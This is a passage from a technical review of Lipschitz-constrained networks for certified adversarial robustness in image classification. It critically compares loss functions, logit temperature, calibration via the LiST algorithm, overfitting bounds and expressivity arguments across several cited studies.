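Training one architecture with different losses gives the most direct comparison. Lai and colleagues used LipConvNet-10, a ten-layer network which they built from their own orthogonal convolutions, with an initial width of 32 channels. The table combines two of their ablations. Tiny-ImageNet contains small photographs in 200 classes.

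| Dataset | Loss | Clean | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | **77.5%** | 62.1% | 44.8% | 29.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Annealed | 76.9% | **63.4%** | **47.2%** | **32.6%** |
| CIFAR-100 | Cross-entropy | 48.5% | 34.1% | 22.6% | 14.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | With regularizer | 48.4% | 34.7% | 23.6% | 15.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Annealed | **48.6%** | **35.4%** | **24.5%** | **16.1%** |
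| Tiny-ImageNet | Cross-entropy | 38.0% | 26.3% | 17.0% | 10.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | With regularizer | 38.5% | 27.1% | 17.8% | **11.7%** |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Annealed | **39.4%** | **28.1%** | **18.2%** | 11.6% |

Both additions improve certified accuracy at every radius. On these two larger datasets, the regularizer lowers clean accuracy little, if at all, and on Tiny-ImageNet it raises clean accuracy by half a point. The annealed loss outperforms the regularizer in seven of the eight comparisons, by up to one point.

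The advantage also holds for other networks. Lai and colleagues compared the two losses in 16 settings that varied the dataset, the width and the type of orthogonal layer. At radius 36/255, the annealed loss had higher certified accuracy in 15 settings and tied in one, with an average gain of 0.6 points. At 108/255, it was higher in 13, tied in one and lower in two. They report no spread across repeated runs, so the individual differences mean little, but such a consistent pattern is unlikely to be chance.

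Tuning may explain part of the advantage on CIFAR-100. Lai and colleagues chose the temperature, offset and exponent of their loss using a network of this type on that dataset, and they mention no corresponding search over γ. They kept the same settings on Tiny-ImageNet, where the gains in clean accuracy were larger, between 0.6 and 1.5 points.

### How much the annealing contributes

The annealed loss differs from plain cross-entropy in temperature, offset and annealing at once. To isolate the annealing, Lai and colleagues would need a network trained with the same temperature and offset and β = 0. Their ablation on CIFAR-100 starts at β = 1:

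| Accuracy | β = 1 | β = 3 | β = 5 | β = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 48.63% | 48.57% | **49.09%** | 49.02% |
| Certified at 36/255 | 35.48% | 35.68% | 35.58% | **35.72%** |
| Certified at 72/255 | 24.36% | **24.78%** | 24.46% | 24.34% |
| Certified at 108/255 | **17.19%** | 16.66% | 16.38% | 16.05% |

As β rises, certified accuracy varies by less than a quarter of a point at 36/255 but falls by more than a point at 108/255, as expected if the loss does less to widen margins that are already wide. Even with β = 1, the network exceeds the earlier cross-entropy result by 1.4 points at 36/255 and 2.8 points at 108/255. Most of the improvement over plain cross-entropy may therefore come from the temperature and offset, though only a run with β = 0 could confirm this. If so, the comparison with the regularizer is also evidence that those two settings can largely replace it.

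Results on larger networks also depend on the baseline. BRONet, a larger architecture by Lai and colleagues, has 37 million parameters in its medium version and 68 million in its large one for the CIFAR datasets. The table shows the change in percentage points when they added the annealed loss to training without extra synthetic images.

| Network and dataset | Clean | At 36/255 | At 72/255 | At 108/255 |
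|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet medium, CIFAR-10 | +0.7 | +0.8 | −0.7 | −2.0 |
| BRONet large, CIFAR-10 | +0.6 | +0.4 | +0.1 | −0.5 |
| BRONet medium, CIFAR-100 | +0.8 | +0.1 | +0.2 | +0.4 |
| BRONet large, CIFAR-100 | +0.7 | 0.0 | +0.5 | +1.1 |
| BRONet, Tiny-ImageNet | +0.7 | +2.1 | +1.9 | +2.0 |
| BRONet, ImageNet | +0.5 | +1.2 | +2.1 | +2.1 |

On CIFAR-10, the annealed loss raises the medium BRONet's clean accuracy by 0.7 points and lowers its certified accuracy at 108/255 by 2.0 points. It had the opposite effect on LipConvNet-10, where clean accuracy fell by 0.6 points and certified accuracy at 108/255 rose by 3.4 points. One likely reason is that BRONet's training also includes EMMA, which sets a separate offset for each rival class. If the baseline already has such an offset, the comparison is no longer between training with an offset and training without one. Lai and colleagues acknowledge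 that results at 108/255 are less consistent and that their settings may not suit other models and datasets.

On ImageNet and Tiny-ImageNet, the annealed loss improves every figure by half a point or more. Moving along the front between accuracy and robustness would improve one and worsen the other, so the baseline loss was not on the front for these datasets. A better choice of temperature and offset might have achieved the same improvement.

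### Where the margins went

The distribution of certified radii on CIFAR-100 fits the differences in pull:

| Loss | Median radius | Variance | Skewness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.258 | 0.073 | 1.21 |
| With regularizer | 0.275 | 0.100 | 1.48 |
| Annealed | 0.284 | 0.080 | 1.05 |

These figures probably cover only correctly classified inputs. The networks misclassify about half of the test images, and if those counted as radius zero, the median would be close to zero.

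The regularizer raises the median slightly, but it increases the variance by 37% and also increases the skewness, which means a longer tail of wide radii. Much of its reward therefore goes to inputs that already had wide margins. The annealed loss raises the median more, increases the variance by only 9%, and produces a shorter tail. Compared with cross-entropy, it puts more inputs at margins between 0.4 and 0.8, which correspond to radii between 0.28 and 0.57. This range starts at about the middle test radius, 72/255 (0.28), and extends somewhat past the largest, 108/255 (0.42).

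A network with a shorter tail should do better at moderate radii but could do worse at large ones. The usual tests stop at radius 108/255, so they do not measure what the regularizer gains at larger radii. At radius 1, for example, the regularized network might do better because of its longer tail.

In later work, Chiron and colleagues cite Lai and colleagues among the sources of their loss but leave out the annealing factor (1 − p)^β. Their Lipschitz constant L takes the place of the temperature, so the offset is the only one of the three parameters that remains in the loss. They vary the offset to move along the accuracy-robustness front.

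## Overfitting, calibration and the choice of temperature

The temperature also affects how much training data a network needs and whether its predicted probabilities match how often it is right. Chiron and colleagues use the predicted probabilities to set the Lipschitz constant during training, so they don't have to train a separate network for each candidate value.

### Training loss and test loss

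A network overfits when it does much better on its training data than on new data. Béthune and colleagues prove that L-Lipschitz functions on a bounded set of inputs cannot keep overfitting the loss as the training set grows. The lowest training loss converges to the lowest expected loss on new data. In outline, the proof goes as follows:

1. The best functions have bounded scores, for the same reason that a minimum exists.
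2. Bounded functions with a fixed Lipschitz constant can differ from one another in only so many ways. For any chosen precision, a finite list of functions contains a close match for each of them.
3. By the law of large numbers, the training loss of every function on the list approaches its expected loss. Because the list is finite, this happens for all of them together.
4. A small change in the scores changes the loss only slightly. The training loss is therefore close to the expected loss for every L-Lipschitz function, including the one that training selects.

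The last step fails for the error rate. Brau and colleagues point out that a classifier's predicted class is discontinuous at the decision boundary, even when its scores are Lipschitz. Moving a score from 0.001 to −0.001 hardly changes the loss, but it turns a correct prediction into an error.

For example, suppose that the labels +1 and −1 are random and that all training inputs are at least 0.1 apart. A 1-Lipschitz function can then output 0.05 or −0.05 at each training input, according to its label, and classify the whole training set correctly. On new inputs with scores of the same size, its error rate is 50%. At logit scale s = 1, however, the loss is 0.668 in training and 0.693 on new data, a gap of only 0.025.

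The gap in the loss equals s times half the size of the scores. A larger training set brings the inputs closer together, which forces the scores, and therefore the gap in the loss, to shrink. The gap in the error rate stays at 50 points. At s = 20, the gap in the loss is 0.5, and the inputs would have to be 20 times closer together to reduce it to 0.025. A higher logit scale therefore needs more data before the training loss is a reliable estimate of the test loss.

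Béthune and colleagues also prove that, for any training set, some unconstrained network has an arbitrarily low training loss and an arbitrarily high test loss. But that network may have to grow with the training set, and they acknowledge that the result no longer applies once the architecture's size is limited.

The convergence theorem gives no rate, so it does not show that 50,000 images are enough. Béthune and colleagues obtain a guarantee on the error rate only for a classifier that abstains whenever the absolute score is below a chosen threshold. Inputs that this classifier labels differently must be at least twice the threshold apart, so a bounded space can hold only finitely many inputs whose labels do not restrict one another. They conclude that a network of any size is safe from overfitting if the threshold is suitable. This gives little practical assurance for images. With a threshold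 of 0.141, the space of all possible CIFAR-10-sized images has room for more than 10^5000 such inputs. Real photographs fill only a tiny part of that space, but the theorem does not take this into account.

### How much data each logit scale needs

To test the theory, Béthune and colleagues trained the same network on between 2% and 100% of the CIFAR-10 training set, or 1,000 to 50,000 images. The earlier table of logit scales comes from the same experiment but covers only the full training set. They left out data augmentation because it would have artificially increased the number of examples. The table below shows validation accuracy, with the best value for each amount of data in bold.

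| Logit scale s | 2% | 5% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 33.8% | 37.4% | 38.7% | 39.4% | 39.3% | 40.6% |
| 0.5 | 36.3% | 41.8% | 43.9% | 44.5% | 44.9% | 45.0% |
| 1 | 38.5% | 43.9% | 47.8% | 50.1% | 50.1% | 51.0% |
| 2 | **38.6%** | **45.6%** | 50.3% | 54.0% | 55.7% | 56.8% |
| 4 | 37.6% | 45.1% | **50.5%** | **57.0%** | 58.8% | 62.1% |
| 8 | 37.8% | 44.5% | 49.1% | 55.5% | **59.6%** | **62.8%** |

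Increasing the training set from 5,000 to 50,000 images adds about one point at s = 0.5 and almost 14 points at s = 8, where the last doubling of the data still adds three. Béthune and colleagues also plotted training accuracy and found that a higher s requires more data to close the gap between training and validation accuracy. The gap is small at low s, but accuracy soon stops improving. An unconstrained network overfitted severely.

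The best logit scale s for validation accuracy rises from 2 with the smallest training set to 8 with the largest. With 1,000 images the choice hardly matters, since every s from 1 to 8 gives an accuracy between 37.6% and 38.6%. Béthune and colleagues appear to have trained one network per setting, each on a fresh random subset, so differences of a point may be noise, but the overall pattern is too regular to be noise.

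For certified accuracy at radius 36/255, the best s rises less, from 1 to 2. At s = 8, more data reduces certified accuracy at large radii. At radius 108/255, it falls from 9.2% with 1,000 training images to 2.0% with 50,000. A larger training set probably contains more pairs of similar images from different classes, and at a high logit scale the network narrows its margins to separate them.

### What calibration measures

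Unconstrained networks can overfit the loss while their error rate keeps improving. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) trained a 110-layer residual network on CIFAR-100. Late in training, the test cross-entropy rose while the test error fell from 29% to 27%. An unconstrained network's logits keep growing after it has fitted its training set, which also makes it overconfident on new images.

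A classifier's confidence is the probability that it assigns to its predicted class. It is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80 out of 100 predictions made with 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. It sorts the n test inputs into bins by confidence and averages the mismatch over the bins, where bin b contains n_b inputs:

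ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · | accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b |

Suppose 60 of 100 predictions have an average confidence of 90% and an accuracy of 80%, while the other 40 have an average confidence of 60% and an accuracy of 65%. The calibration error is 0.6 · 10 + 0.4 · 5 = 8 percentage points. Without the absolute value, the gaps partly cancel and leave the average confidence minus the overall accuracy, here +4 points. A positive value means the network is overconfident on average.

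A classifier can have low calibration error without being useful. With ten equally common classes, one that always assigns each class a probability of 10% is perfectly calibrated, because its predictions are right 10% of the time.

The standard correction for an overconfident network is temperature scaling. After training, the user divides all the logits by T, chosen to give the lowest cross-entropy on held-out data. A value of T above 1 reduces confidence, and a value below 1 increases it. Guo and colleagues found this single parameter surprisingly effective on most datasets. Unlike the training temperature t, T only rescales the outputs of a trained network, so it changes neither the predictions nor the certified radii.

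### From underconfident to overconfident

Chiron and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, each with a fixed Lipschitz constant L. The networks go from strongly underconfident to overconfident as L increases. The average confidence below is calculated from their results.

| L | Expected calibration error | Average confidence | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.0% | 40.1% | −23.0 points |
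| 4 | 13.5% | 64.7% | −13.5 points |
| 16 | 3.2% | 82.3% | −3.2 points |
| 32 | 1.6% | 88.2% | +1.5 points |
| 128 | 5.5% | 94.1% | +5.5 points |

The network with L = 1 classifies 63.1% of the test images correctly, but its average confidence is only about 40%. A low Lipschitz constant limits confidence. For a confidence of 90%, the logit of the predicted class must exceed every other logit by a margin of at least log 9, or 2.2. The margins of two inputs from different classes can add up to at most √2·L·d, where d is the distance between the inputs. Both inputs can therefore reach 90% confidence only if they are at least 3.1/L apart, which is 3.1 at L = 1 and about 0.1 at L = 32.

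At L = 128 this limit matters little, and the network is overconfident. An unconstrained ResNet-18 was also overconfident, with a calibration error of 4.7%. Robust training does not necessarily correct overconfidence. The same architecture trained on adversarial examples was overconfident by 7.6 points.

Calibrating the finished 1-Lipschitz network takes much less than a 32-fold increase in scale. Chiron and colleagues found that multiplying its logits by about 1.85 minimized its calibration error. They attribute the difference to accuracy, since the network with L = 1 makes many more mistakes and so has a lower calibrated confidence. Retraining with L = 1.85 would not give a calibrated network, because the new network would be more accurate and its confidence would again be too low. Chiron and colleagues therefore repeat the correction throughout training.

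### How LiST sets the Lipschitz constant

Their algorithm, Lipschitz Scaling Training or LiST, holds back 10% of the training images as a calibration set. It then repeats three steps:

1. Train for one epoch on the other 90% with the current constant L. The loss may include an offset.
2. Compute the logits on the calibration set and find the T that minimizes their cross-entropy. This step uses no offset.
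3. Replace L by L/T and rescale the layers to match.

If the network is underconfident, T is below 1 and L increases, while an overconfident network gives T above 1 and L decreases. For example, at L = 40, T = 1.05 lowers L to 38.1. The process is in equilibrium when T = 1, because rescaling the logits would then not reduce the cross-entropy on the calibration set.

The search ends when L has varied by less than 0.1% over 30 epochs. Checking only that T is close to 1 in a single epoch would be a weaker criterion, because small corrections compound, and L would grow by 35% if T stayed at 0.99 for 30 epochs. Once L has settled, the algorithm fixes it and trains for another 100 epochs on all the images, including the calibration set.

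Chiron and colleagues started the search on CIFAR-10 from L = 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10. In each run, L first rose quickly, because an untrained network has low confidence. L then fell slowly as the network became overconfident. The final values differed by less than 3%, and the paper gives L ≈ 34.7 as the result.

The offset gives the user a way to choose a different balance between accuracy and robustness. These are the averages over three runs on CIFAR-10:

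| Offset | Clean | Certified at 36/255 | AutoAttack at 0.5 | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.6% | 34.5% | 43.3% | 0.8% |
| 3 | 76.9% | 63.1% | 53.0% | 1.2% |

The offset of 3 applies to the logits of an L-Lipschitz network, so for the equivalent 1-Lipschitz network it is 3/L. Training with it widens the margins, which raises the network's confidence. The calibration step does not take the offset into account, so it lowers L in response to the higher confidence. Chiron and colleagues do not report the final L for this setting, but the accuracies are close to those of the network with L fixed at 4, which had 78.2% clean and 62.1% certified accuracy.

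Those two networks differ mainly in calibration. With L fixed at 4 and no offset, the calibration error was 13.5%. In conference slides from 2026, Chiron and colleagues claim that LiST consistently outperforms networks with a fixed constant, which is true of calibration error in their CIFAR-10 results. In accuracy and robustness, LiST with an offset of 3 is about as good as the network with fixed L: its certified accuracy is one point higher and its clean accuracy one point lower.

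### Less data, lower L

Chiron and colleagues also ran LiST without an offset on smaller parts of CIFAR-10:

| Training images | Final L | Clean | Certified at 36/255 | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.2 | 52.5% | 30.1% | 2.2% |
| 5,000 | 12.9 | 71.7% | 37.4% | 2.6% |
| 10,000 | 15.7 | 77.4% | **37.6%** | 1.5% |
| 25,000 | 27.1 | 83.7% | 30.1% | 1.3% |
| 50,000 | 34.7 | **86.9%** | 25.8% | 1.3% |

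They attribute the fall in L to the reduced complexity of the task, but overfitting seems a more direct explanation. With fewer images, a network with a large L fits its training set too closely and becomes overconfident on the calibration set, so the algorithm lowers L. This is consistent with the experiment of Béthune and colleagues, in which the best logit scale was also lower with less data.

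Certified accuracy is almost 12 points higher with 10,000 images than with 50,000. With more data, the network stays calibrated at a larger L, and the algorithm accepts that L even though it reduces certified accuracy. The extra data can hardly be harmful in itself. Chiron and colleagues acknowledge that the calibrated point does not necessarily maximize certified robustness. On CIFAR-10 it falls far short of the maximum, since the network with L fixed at 4 certified 62.1% of the test images.

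### Two results for the same setting

The tables give two different certified accuracies for LiST without an offset on CIFAR-10 with all 50,000 training images. The figure is 34.5%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points, in the comparison with other methods, but 25.8% in the experiment on training set size. The paper gives L ≈ 34.7 for both. Neither the final training phase nor the spread between starting values explains the difference. Certified accuracy was already 25.4% before the final phase, and a 3% change in L should change certified accuracy by only about a point.

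The paper's appendix does not explain the difference. In the comparison with other methods, clean accuracy is slightly lower, accuracy under attack is higher and the network is less confident, all of which would follow from a smaller L. Interpolating each of these measurements between the fixed networks with L = 16 and L = 32 suggests a value of L between 25 and 30. The lower certified accuracy fits L ≈ 34.7 better. The higher certified accuracy may therefore come from runs that stopped at a smaller L, though confirming this would require the value of L in each run.

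### Is the calibrated constant a good choice?

Chiron and colleagues prove that a calibrated L exists if T is below 1 for some small L, above 1 for some larger L, and varies continuously in between, because T must then equal 1 somewhere in that range. They concede that gradient descent does not guarantee this continuity. They have not proved that there is only one such L.

The four starting values are weaker evidence for uniqueness than they seem, because all four were below 34.7 and in every run L first rose and then came down. If there were several calibrated values, runs that all descend from above might still stop at the same one. The result also depends on the architecture, the data augmentation and the optimizer. LiST settled at about 25 on CIFAR-100 and 15 on Tiny-ImageNet, in a single run on each.

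A more basic objection is that calibration does not require a particular L. Post-hoc temperature scaling can correct the average confidence of a network trained with any L, without changing its accuracy or its certificates. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) uses it when comparing models, because differences in overall confidence can hide other trends. Chiron and colleagues evaluated all their baselines without this correction. Temperature scaling might have made the network with L = 4 well calibrated too, while keeping its certified accuracy of 62.1%.

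LiST has one practical advantage over post-hoc scaling, in that it can return the calibration images to the training set. Doing so raised clean accuracy by only 0.02 points on CIFAR-10, 0.3 on CIFAR-100 and 0.5 on Tiny-ImageNet, and certified accuracy by 0.3 to 0.6 points. Calibration error changed by at most 0.3 points.

A model that is well calibrated on unperturbed images may also be poorly calibrated under attack. *CalCErt* (2026), a paper on certifying calibration in medical image classification, notes that a model may stay well calibrated while misclassifying perturbed inputs, and that robust accuracy does not imply robust calibration. The Lipschitz constant limits how far an adversary can change the confidence. A perturbation of length ε changes the lead over each rival by at most √2·L·ε, and so changes the odds the network assigns to a class by at most a factor of exp(√2·L·ε). At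 radius 36/255, this factor is about 2.2 for L = 4 but about 1,000 for L = 34.7.

### Changing the temperature during training

LiST also does not necessarily require less computation than a grid search. On CIFAR-10 it took about 2,200 epochs, roughly equal to seven of the 300-epoch runs that Béthune and colleagues used for their much smaller networks. Each LiST run took about 15 hours on one graphics card, although Chiron and colleagues say that evaluating the network less often would shorten this considerably.

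Béthune and colleagues suggest replacing the grid search with a single run in which the logit scale s changes gradually. Their Fashion-MNIST experiment supports this, since the final balance between accuracy and robustness depended on the final s and not on where training started. A user could measure certified accuracy on held-out images throughout the run and keep the best network for the radius of interest, which, unlike calibration, would select for certified accuracy directly. But each of their runs changed s only by a factor of two, and networks at high s needed more epochs to catch up, so a schedule covering a wide range would have to change s slowly.

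## Were Lipschitz networks wrongly judged inexpressive?

At the default temperature, 1-Lipschitz networks usually classify far fewer images correctly than unconstrained ones, possibly because a function with such a limited slope cannot represent a complicated classifier. Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, wrote that Lipschitz-based approaches "suffer from some representational limitations" that may keep them from working on harder problems. Béthune and colleagues quote this sentence as a common misconception and blame the low accuracy partly on the default temperature. But Huster and colleagues studied how large the certificates can be, whereas Béthune and colleagues mainly discuss accuracy.

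### What Huster and colleagues proved

Huster and colleagues first prove that a good Lipschitz classifier exists for any finite dataset in which inputs with different labels are more than c apart. In its 1-Lipschitz form, their function equals c/2 at every input labelled +1 and −c/2 at every input labelled −1. Around each input it returns to zero with slope 1 over a distance of c/2. No peak overlaps a trough, so the function classifies every input correctly with a certified radius of c/2.

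In CIFAR-10, 95% of the images are at least 4.58 away from the nearest image of another class, so a 1-Lipschitz function could classify them with a certified radius of about 2.29. The largest radius usually tested is 1. Such a function would probably generalize poorly, but the distances between images leave room for large certificates.

The proven limitation arises when a certifier bounds the Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network by multiplying the norms of its layers. A simple example is the absolute value |x|. Its slope is never steeper than 1, and a network can compute it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), but the norms of the two layers multiply to 2. The certifier therefore overestimates the slope by a factor of two and halves every certified radius.

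No ReLU network can represent |x| with layer norms that multiply to less than 2. The proof uses intrinsic variability, which is the total change in slope along a line through the input space plus the absolute slopes at its two ends. For |x|, the slope changes by 2 and has size 1 at each end, so its intrinsic variability is 4. If a network's layer norms multiply to k, its intrinsic variability is at most 2k, so |x| requires k ≥ 2. A function that oscillates many times requires a much larger k, even if its slope stays between −1 and 1.

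The theorem measures distance by the largest change to any single input value (the ℓ∞ distance). Huster and colleagues extend it to Euclidean distance because, they argue, a matrix's Euclidean norm never exceeds its ℓ∞ norm. That is false in general, since the column (1, 1) has a Euclidean norm of √2 and an ℓ∞ norm of 1. Even if it were true, the Euclidean constraint would be looser, so a limit under the stricter ℓ∞ constraint would not carry over.

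A direct argument does show that a network cannot represent |x| if every layer has a Euclidean norm of at most 1. Each first-layer unit with a nonzero weight outputs zero either for large positive x or for large negative x. The squared weights add up to at most 1 and later layers cannot increase distances, so the squared slopes at the two ends also add up to at most 1. The slopes of |x| are −1 and 1, and their squares add up to 2.

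### ReLU and sorting activations

Béthune and colleagues cite a related result by Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2019) about norm-preserving networks, in which the gradient keeps its full length through every layer. With ReLU, such a network can compute only an affine function, so with a single output its decision boundary is flat regardless of the temperature or offset.

The sorting activation MaxMin removes this restriction. A network can use it to compute |x| in three steps:

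1. The first layer maps x to the pair (x/√2, −x/√2).
2. MaxMin puts the larger value first, which gives (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2).
3. The last layer subtracts the second value from the first and divides by √2, which gives |x|.

Both layers have norm 1, so the product of the norms now equals the true Lipschitz constant. Huster and colleagues had called for a family of networks that could represent any Lipschitz function with a tight bound. According to Béthune and colleagues, Anil and colleagues proved that sorting networks with suitable norm constraints can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with a single output. The 2018 criticism was therefore right about the ReLU networks it examined but does not apply to all Lipschitz networks.

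The default temperature probably doesn't explain the experiments of Huster and colleagues either. They trained ReLU networks on MNIST with a penalty on the product of the layer norms. Strengthening the penalty widened the certified region at first, but eventually only reduced accuracy on both training and test data. Adding layers helped little. The penalty allows L to vary during training, and cross-entropy depends only on the product s·L. Doubling the logit scale s therefore has the same effect as halving the penalty's weight, so by trying different weights they in effect tried different temperatures.

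A tighter bound, which treats two layers together, gave better results on MNIST. Along one line through the input space, the function learned with this bound had an intrinsic variability above 2k, so no ReLU network with the same bound k on the product of its layer norms could have represented it. This suggests that the limit also mattered in practice.

### The same decisions at a smaller scale

Béthune and colleagues' main argument about accuracy relies on the rescaling described earlier. Dividing an unconstrained network g by its Lipschitz constant L gives a 1-Lipschitz function that makes the same predictions. A 1-Lipschitz function can therefore match the accuracy of any unconstrained network.

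For a plain ReLU network, the argument also works layer by layer. Dividing each weight matrix by its norm, and each bias by the product of all the norms up to that layer, gives every layer norm 1. This shrinks the logits by a common factor, so the predictions don't change. This is compatible with the limit on |x|. A classifier that separates points with |x| < 1 from the rest can use either |x| − 1 or half that function. A ReLU network with two layers of norm 1 can compute the halved function, which gives the same decisions but certificates half as large. The restriction on ReLU networks thus reduces the certified radius rather than the accuracy.

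As the ResNet-56 example in the first section showed, rescaling a network can leave its margins too small for useful certificates, even when we divide by the true Lipschitz constant. A certifier that uses only the product of the layer norms would have to divide by an even larger number.

Training also has to find the rescaled function, and it may fail to do so at the default temperature because cross-entropy can favor wider margins on easy inputs over correct predictions on hard ones, as in the earlier examples.

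Béthune and colleagues acknowledge that a Lipschitz constraint limits regression, where the size of the output matters. For example, no 1-Lipschitz function can equal 2x. Classification needs only the right order of the logits, but cross-entropy also depends on their size. With two classes, its expected value is lowest when s·f(x) equals the log-odds of the label. For the predicted probability to go from 1% to 99%, f must rise by 9.2/s, so a 1-Lipschitz function needs inputs at least 9.2 apart at s = 1, but only 0.46 apart at s = 20. At the default s = 1, the function may therefore be unable to match the probabilities even where it could classify every input correctly.

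### Any boundary between separate classes

Béthune and colleagues also prove directly that a 1-Lipschitz function can produce any decision boundary between two closed classes, where "closed" means that each class contains its own edge. On a closed and bounded set of inputs, two such classes that don't overlap must be some positive distance apart. The construction draws the boundary through the points equally far from both classes. It then assigns each input its distance to this boundary, with a positive sign on one side and a negative sign on the other. In Euclidean space, the proof is short:

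1. If x and x′ are on the same side, their distances to the boundary differ by at most the distance between x and x′, by the triangle inequality.
2. If they are on opposite sides, the straight line between them crosses the boundary. The part up to the crossing is at least as long as the distance from x to the boundary, and the rest is at least as long as the distance from x′. The two scores have opposite signs, so they differ by at most the length of the line.
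3. Moving an input straight towards the nearest boundary point changes its score by exactly the distance moved. The function therefore has slope 1 almost everywhere.

The proof doesn't depend on the shape of the boundary. To illustrate this, Béthune and colleagues trained a 1-Lipschitz network on a boundary shaped like a Koch snowflake, a jagged fractal curve, after four rounds of refinement. They computed the signed distance at 160,000 grid points and fitted the network to these values until the mean absolute error fell below 1. The experiment shows that the network can approximate a complicated signed distance function when trained directly on its values, but not that it would learn the function by training with cross-entropy.

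For more than two classes, the construction sets the predicted class's logit to the distance d from the boundary and all the others to zero. The function is still 1-Lipschitz, but its margin is d, so the usual formula gives a certified radius of only d/√2, or about 71% of the distance.

A network can classify every input correctly without matching the signed distance function exactly. If the two classes are at least 2r apart, the signed distance at every input has an absolute value of at least r, so any approximation with an error below r classifies them all correctly. For two classes, the approximation theorem of Anil and colleagues guarantees that a large enough sorting network can achieve this under their norm constraints. Nobody has proved such a theorem for the orthogonal networks used in practice.

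The existence of an accurate Lipschitz function is also weak evidence about what a network can learn. The function that Huster and colleagues constructed classifies its training data perfectly, but it outputs zero, and so makes no decision, for any new input that is not close to a training example.

### Memorizing random labels

Béthune and colleagues tested actual networks by replacing the labels of CIFAR-100 with random ones, which a network can fit only by memorizing the training set. Their network had two orthogonal layers of 1,024 units each with a sorting activation, followed by an output layer with a capped norm, for a total of about 4.3 million weights. They trained for 250 epochs on pixel values from 0 to 1, without data augmentation. The table shows the results on the training set for cross-entropy and for the loss that combines the hinge with the Wasserstein objective.

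| Loss | Training accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, s = 256 | 99.9% | 38.2% | 2.1% |
| Hinge with Wasserstein term | 99.8% | 91% | 19% |

The paper's text gives the best training accuracy as 99.96%. Accuracy on new images was 1%, the same as guessing. The product of the layers' norms was 1.002, so the networks were 1-Lipschitz to within a small numerical error.

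With the hinge loss, the network memorized almost all the labels and also certified most of them at a radius of 36/255. The difference between the losses fits the earlier account of high logit scales. At s = 256, if the correct logit leads 99 equal rivals by 0.05, the cross-entropy gradient is about 0.03% of its maximum. A radius of 36/255 requires a margin of 0.2, so cross-entropy almost stops widening the margins long before they are wide enough.

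These results show that orthogonal networks can fit very irregular labels. Béthune and colleagues report no run at the default temperature, s = 1, so we can't tell from these results how well the networks would have fit the labels at that setting.

### How much the default explains

Béthune and colleagues also point to the 88.2% validation accuracy that one of their small convolutional networks reached on CIFAR-10 with a tuned loss. The network had no residual connections, batch normalization or dropout, all of which often improve ordinary networks. This is good evidence that a 1-Lipschitz network can be accurate. It is weaker evidence against the default temperature, because the pixel values ran from 0 to 256, which made even s = 1 equivalent to s = 256 for pixels scaled from 0 to 1. The experiment also included only 1-Lipschitz networks, so it can't show whether an unconstrained network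 of the same design would have done better.

The Fashion-MNIST runs suggest that a low logit scale can prevent a network from fitting its training data. One network that finished at s = 2 classified 78.4% of the training images and 77.5% of the validation images correctly. These figures are less than a point apart, so overfitting can't explain the low score. A lack of capacity also seems unlikely, because another orthogonal network memorized random labels for a much harder set of images, although the two architectures differ.

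The ResNet-18 comparison by Chiron and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how much the logit scale matters on CIFAR-10. The unconstrained network reached 92.9% clean accuracy and the one with L = 1 reached 63.1%, a gap of 29.8 points. Raising L to 128, which is equivalent to a logit scale of 128, narrowed the gap to 4.4 points. The scale alone therefore accounts for about 85% of the gap, which supports the claim that the default was partly to blame and, in this network's case, largely to blame.

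Raising the logit scale improves accuracy but weakens the certificates. At L = 128, certified accuracy at 36/255 was 0.8%. The network with L = 4 had the highest certified accuracy at that radius among the fixed constants in the results table, but it was still 14.8 points less accurate than the unconstrained network. The accuracy reached with a higher logit scale counters the objection that Lipschitz networks cannot be accurate, but it does not resolve the concern of Huster and colleagues that they may be unable to combine accuracy with large certificates.

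Chiron and colleagues write that fixing L at 1 often hinders a network's expressivity, although two of them, Mamalet and Serrurier, also worked on the earlier reply. Their remark is reasonable for a network trained with the default loss. But their own equivalence between L and the temperature implies that raising the logit scale would remove the restriction on accuracy just as well as raising L.

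### The remaining gap

The last 4.4 points must come from limits on which functions the constrained architecture can represent or which ones training finds. They cannot come from a limit on 1-Lipschitz functions in general, because dividing the unconstrained ResNet-18 by its Lipschitz constant gives a 1-Lipschitz function with 92.9% accuracy. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2025) likewise describes Lipschitz networks as restricting which models training can learn.

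The constraint may still have some effect at L = 128. Increasing L from 32 to 128 raised clean accuracy by 1.8 points, so accuracy had not levelled off. If each further doubling added another 0.9 points, the average over these two doublings, the gap would close at an L of about 3,700. Such a network would certify almost no predictions at the usual radii, but training it would show whether the architecture itself limits accuracy.

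Chiron and colleagues also used different architectures, a standard ResNet-18 for the unconstrained networks and a separate version for the constrained ones. A standard ResNet-18 contains batch normalization, which stretches activations when their standard deviation is small, so a network with a fixed Lipschitz constant must restrict or omit this step. Béthune and colleagues list batch normalization and residual connections among the elements that benefit unconstrained networks.

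Residual connections pose a different problem. They add a block's input to its output. A 1-Lipschitz network can average the two instead, which keeps its constant at 1, but Béthune and colleagues point out that the average of two functions with slope 1 has a smaller slope unless their gradients point in the same direction. If the gradients were perpendicular, each block would multiply the slope by 1/√2, and the eight blocks of a ResNet-18 would reduce it to 1/16. The network's certificates would then be loose, because it would use only a fraction of its permitted slope. Béthune and colleagues therefore used networks without residual connections.

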